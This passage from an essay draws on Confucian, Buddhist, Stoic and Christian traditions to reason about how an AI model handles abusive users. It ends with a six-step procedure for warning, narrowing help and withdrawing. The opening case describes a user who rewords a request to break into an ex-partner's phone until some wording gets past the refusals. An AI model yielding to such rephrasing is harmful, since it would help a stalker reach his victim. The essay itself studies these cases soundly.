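A third user wants to break into his former girlfriend's phone and rewords the request each time the assistant refuses. His manners make no difference because the problem is complicity, and the traditions that consider complicity agree that the assistant must keep refusing. They disagree about what else it should do. Confucius's great minister would leave, while an ordinary official would refuse that order and continue his other work. Zhu and colleagues would add a rebuke, since the user hasn't yet done anything. Aquinas thought that correction meant to protect others should continue even if the offender takes it badly.

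Lange and colleagues would match the response to the seriousness of the violation, generally starting with the mildest one. By "disengaging" they mostly mean refusing a request, not ending a conversation. So the assistant should refuse, give its reason once and offer help with anything legitimate, such as how to recover from a breakup. If he only repeats the request, the assistant has good reason to end the conversation, because each new attempt gives him another chance to find a wording that works. But this makes the woman safer only if the assistant also refuses in the next chat, so consistent refusals protect her more than ending any one conversation. If he seems about to hurt her, the assistant may do more good by staying, and Anthropic's exception for people at risk covers this case.

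### People who could come to harm

When an insulting user hints that he wants to die, most of the reasons for leaving no longer apply. Benedict sent wise monks to console even a man the community had excluded. The Buddha's monks were lenient with an offender who had little faith left. Epictetus kept arguing with a friend who had resolved to die. The passages that favour leaving are mostly meant to protect the speaker's own progress, as when a monk leaves someone with whom his practice is not progressing. An assistant has no such progress to protect, so in this case the argument that patience should have no limit when it takes nothing from the speaker is right.

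If he has rejected a recommendation to get help, the assistant can ask what stops him from getting it. Repeating the recommendation may drive him away, and dropping it may leave him without help. The assistant can let the insults pass, since objecting to them would turn the conversation to his manners. Because it has to judge the danger from text, it should stay when the signs are unclear. Spending an extra hour with an angry person who is safe does little harm, but leaving someone who is in danger could result in their death.

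In the last case, a pharmacist insults an assistant all evening while using it to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. If the assistant stopped, much of the harm would fall on patients. Lange and colleagues count harm to third parties as a reason to hold users to account, but withdrawing can also cause such harm. Zisi stayed in Wei during the raid for a similar reason. The assistant should therefore keep checking prescriptions, and can object to the insults while doing so.

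The patients' interests can also require a refusal. If the pharmacist asks the assistant to hide a dispensing error, it should decline, even if he is polite. In both situations it has to ask who would be worse off if it complied and who would be worse off if it stopped.

An assistant that withdraws partway through a task shouldn't leave a hazard behind. Anthropic already requires people who use Claude to control equipment that could injure someone to ensure that the equipment stops or holds a safe state if it loses its connection to the company's services. The Confucian officer who left his sacrificial vessels with a colleague before crossing the border also arranged a handover. An assistant could finish or undo its current step, save the work and list what remains.

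### A candidate procedure

These cases suggest a procedure for abusive users, although no single tradition contains all of it. The final rule overrides the others. An assistant should refuse a harmful request without going through these steps first.

1. *Check one's own fault.* This is Mencius's self-examination, preferably in Legge's version, where the gentleman treats the other man better and sees what happens. The assistant rereads the request, corrects any mistake and makes a proper attempt.
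2. *Warn.* Matthew and Benedict both begin with a private warning. The assistant names the behaviour and explains what will happen if it continues. Guey and colleagues give an example of a reply that sets a boundary while offering help: "I can help, but I will not engage with insults".
3. *Offer a narrower way to continue.* Seneca wanted a man to retreat from public life by stages, giving up only what he could no longer do. An assistant might ask for just the error message and reply with just the correction. Lange and colleagues similarly suggest a more neutral tone and a basic level of help before anything stricter.
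4. *Leave without reproach.* The officer in the *Book of Rites* doesn't protest his innocence, and Marcus Aurelius keeps away from the rough wrestler without hating him. Complete silence would hide the reason, however, which is why Confucius sang for Ru Bei. The assistant gives the reason in a sentence and passes no verdict on the user's character.
5. *Keep a way back.* A Buddhist preceptor has to accept his pupil's apology, and Mencius left Qi slowly in case the king sent for him. The assistant tells the user how to resume, which makes its departure a soft withdrawal. It shouldn't insist on an apology, because the user can get around that by opening a new chat, and stopping the abuse is enough.
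6. *Never leave someone in danger.* Benedict's care for the excluded monk comes closest to this, but no tradition states it without exceptions. Mencius let scholars move away once a ruler began slaughtering the common people. He was protecting people whom the ruler might kill next, and an assistant in a chat window is in no such position.

The traditions don't agree on how many warnings to give. An assistant that loses nothing by waiting can give more than one, but it should give fewer if the user enjoys them. Such a user can restart the sequence in a new chat, much as the children hit the robot tortoise to make it hide. The procedure has no remedy for this, and an assistant that can't remember the previous chat won't notice the repetition. Only the company could notice it, by looking at the account as a whole.
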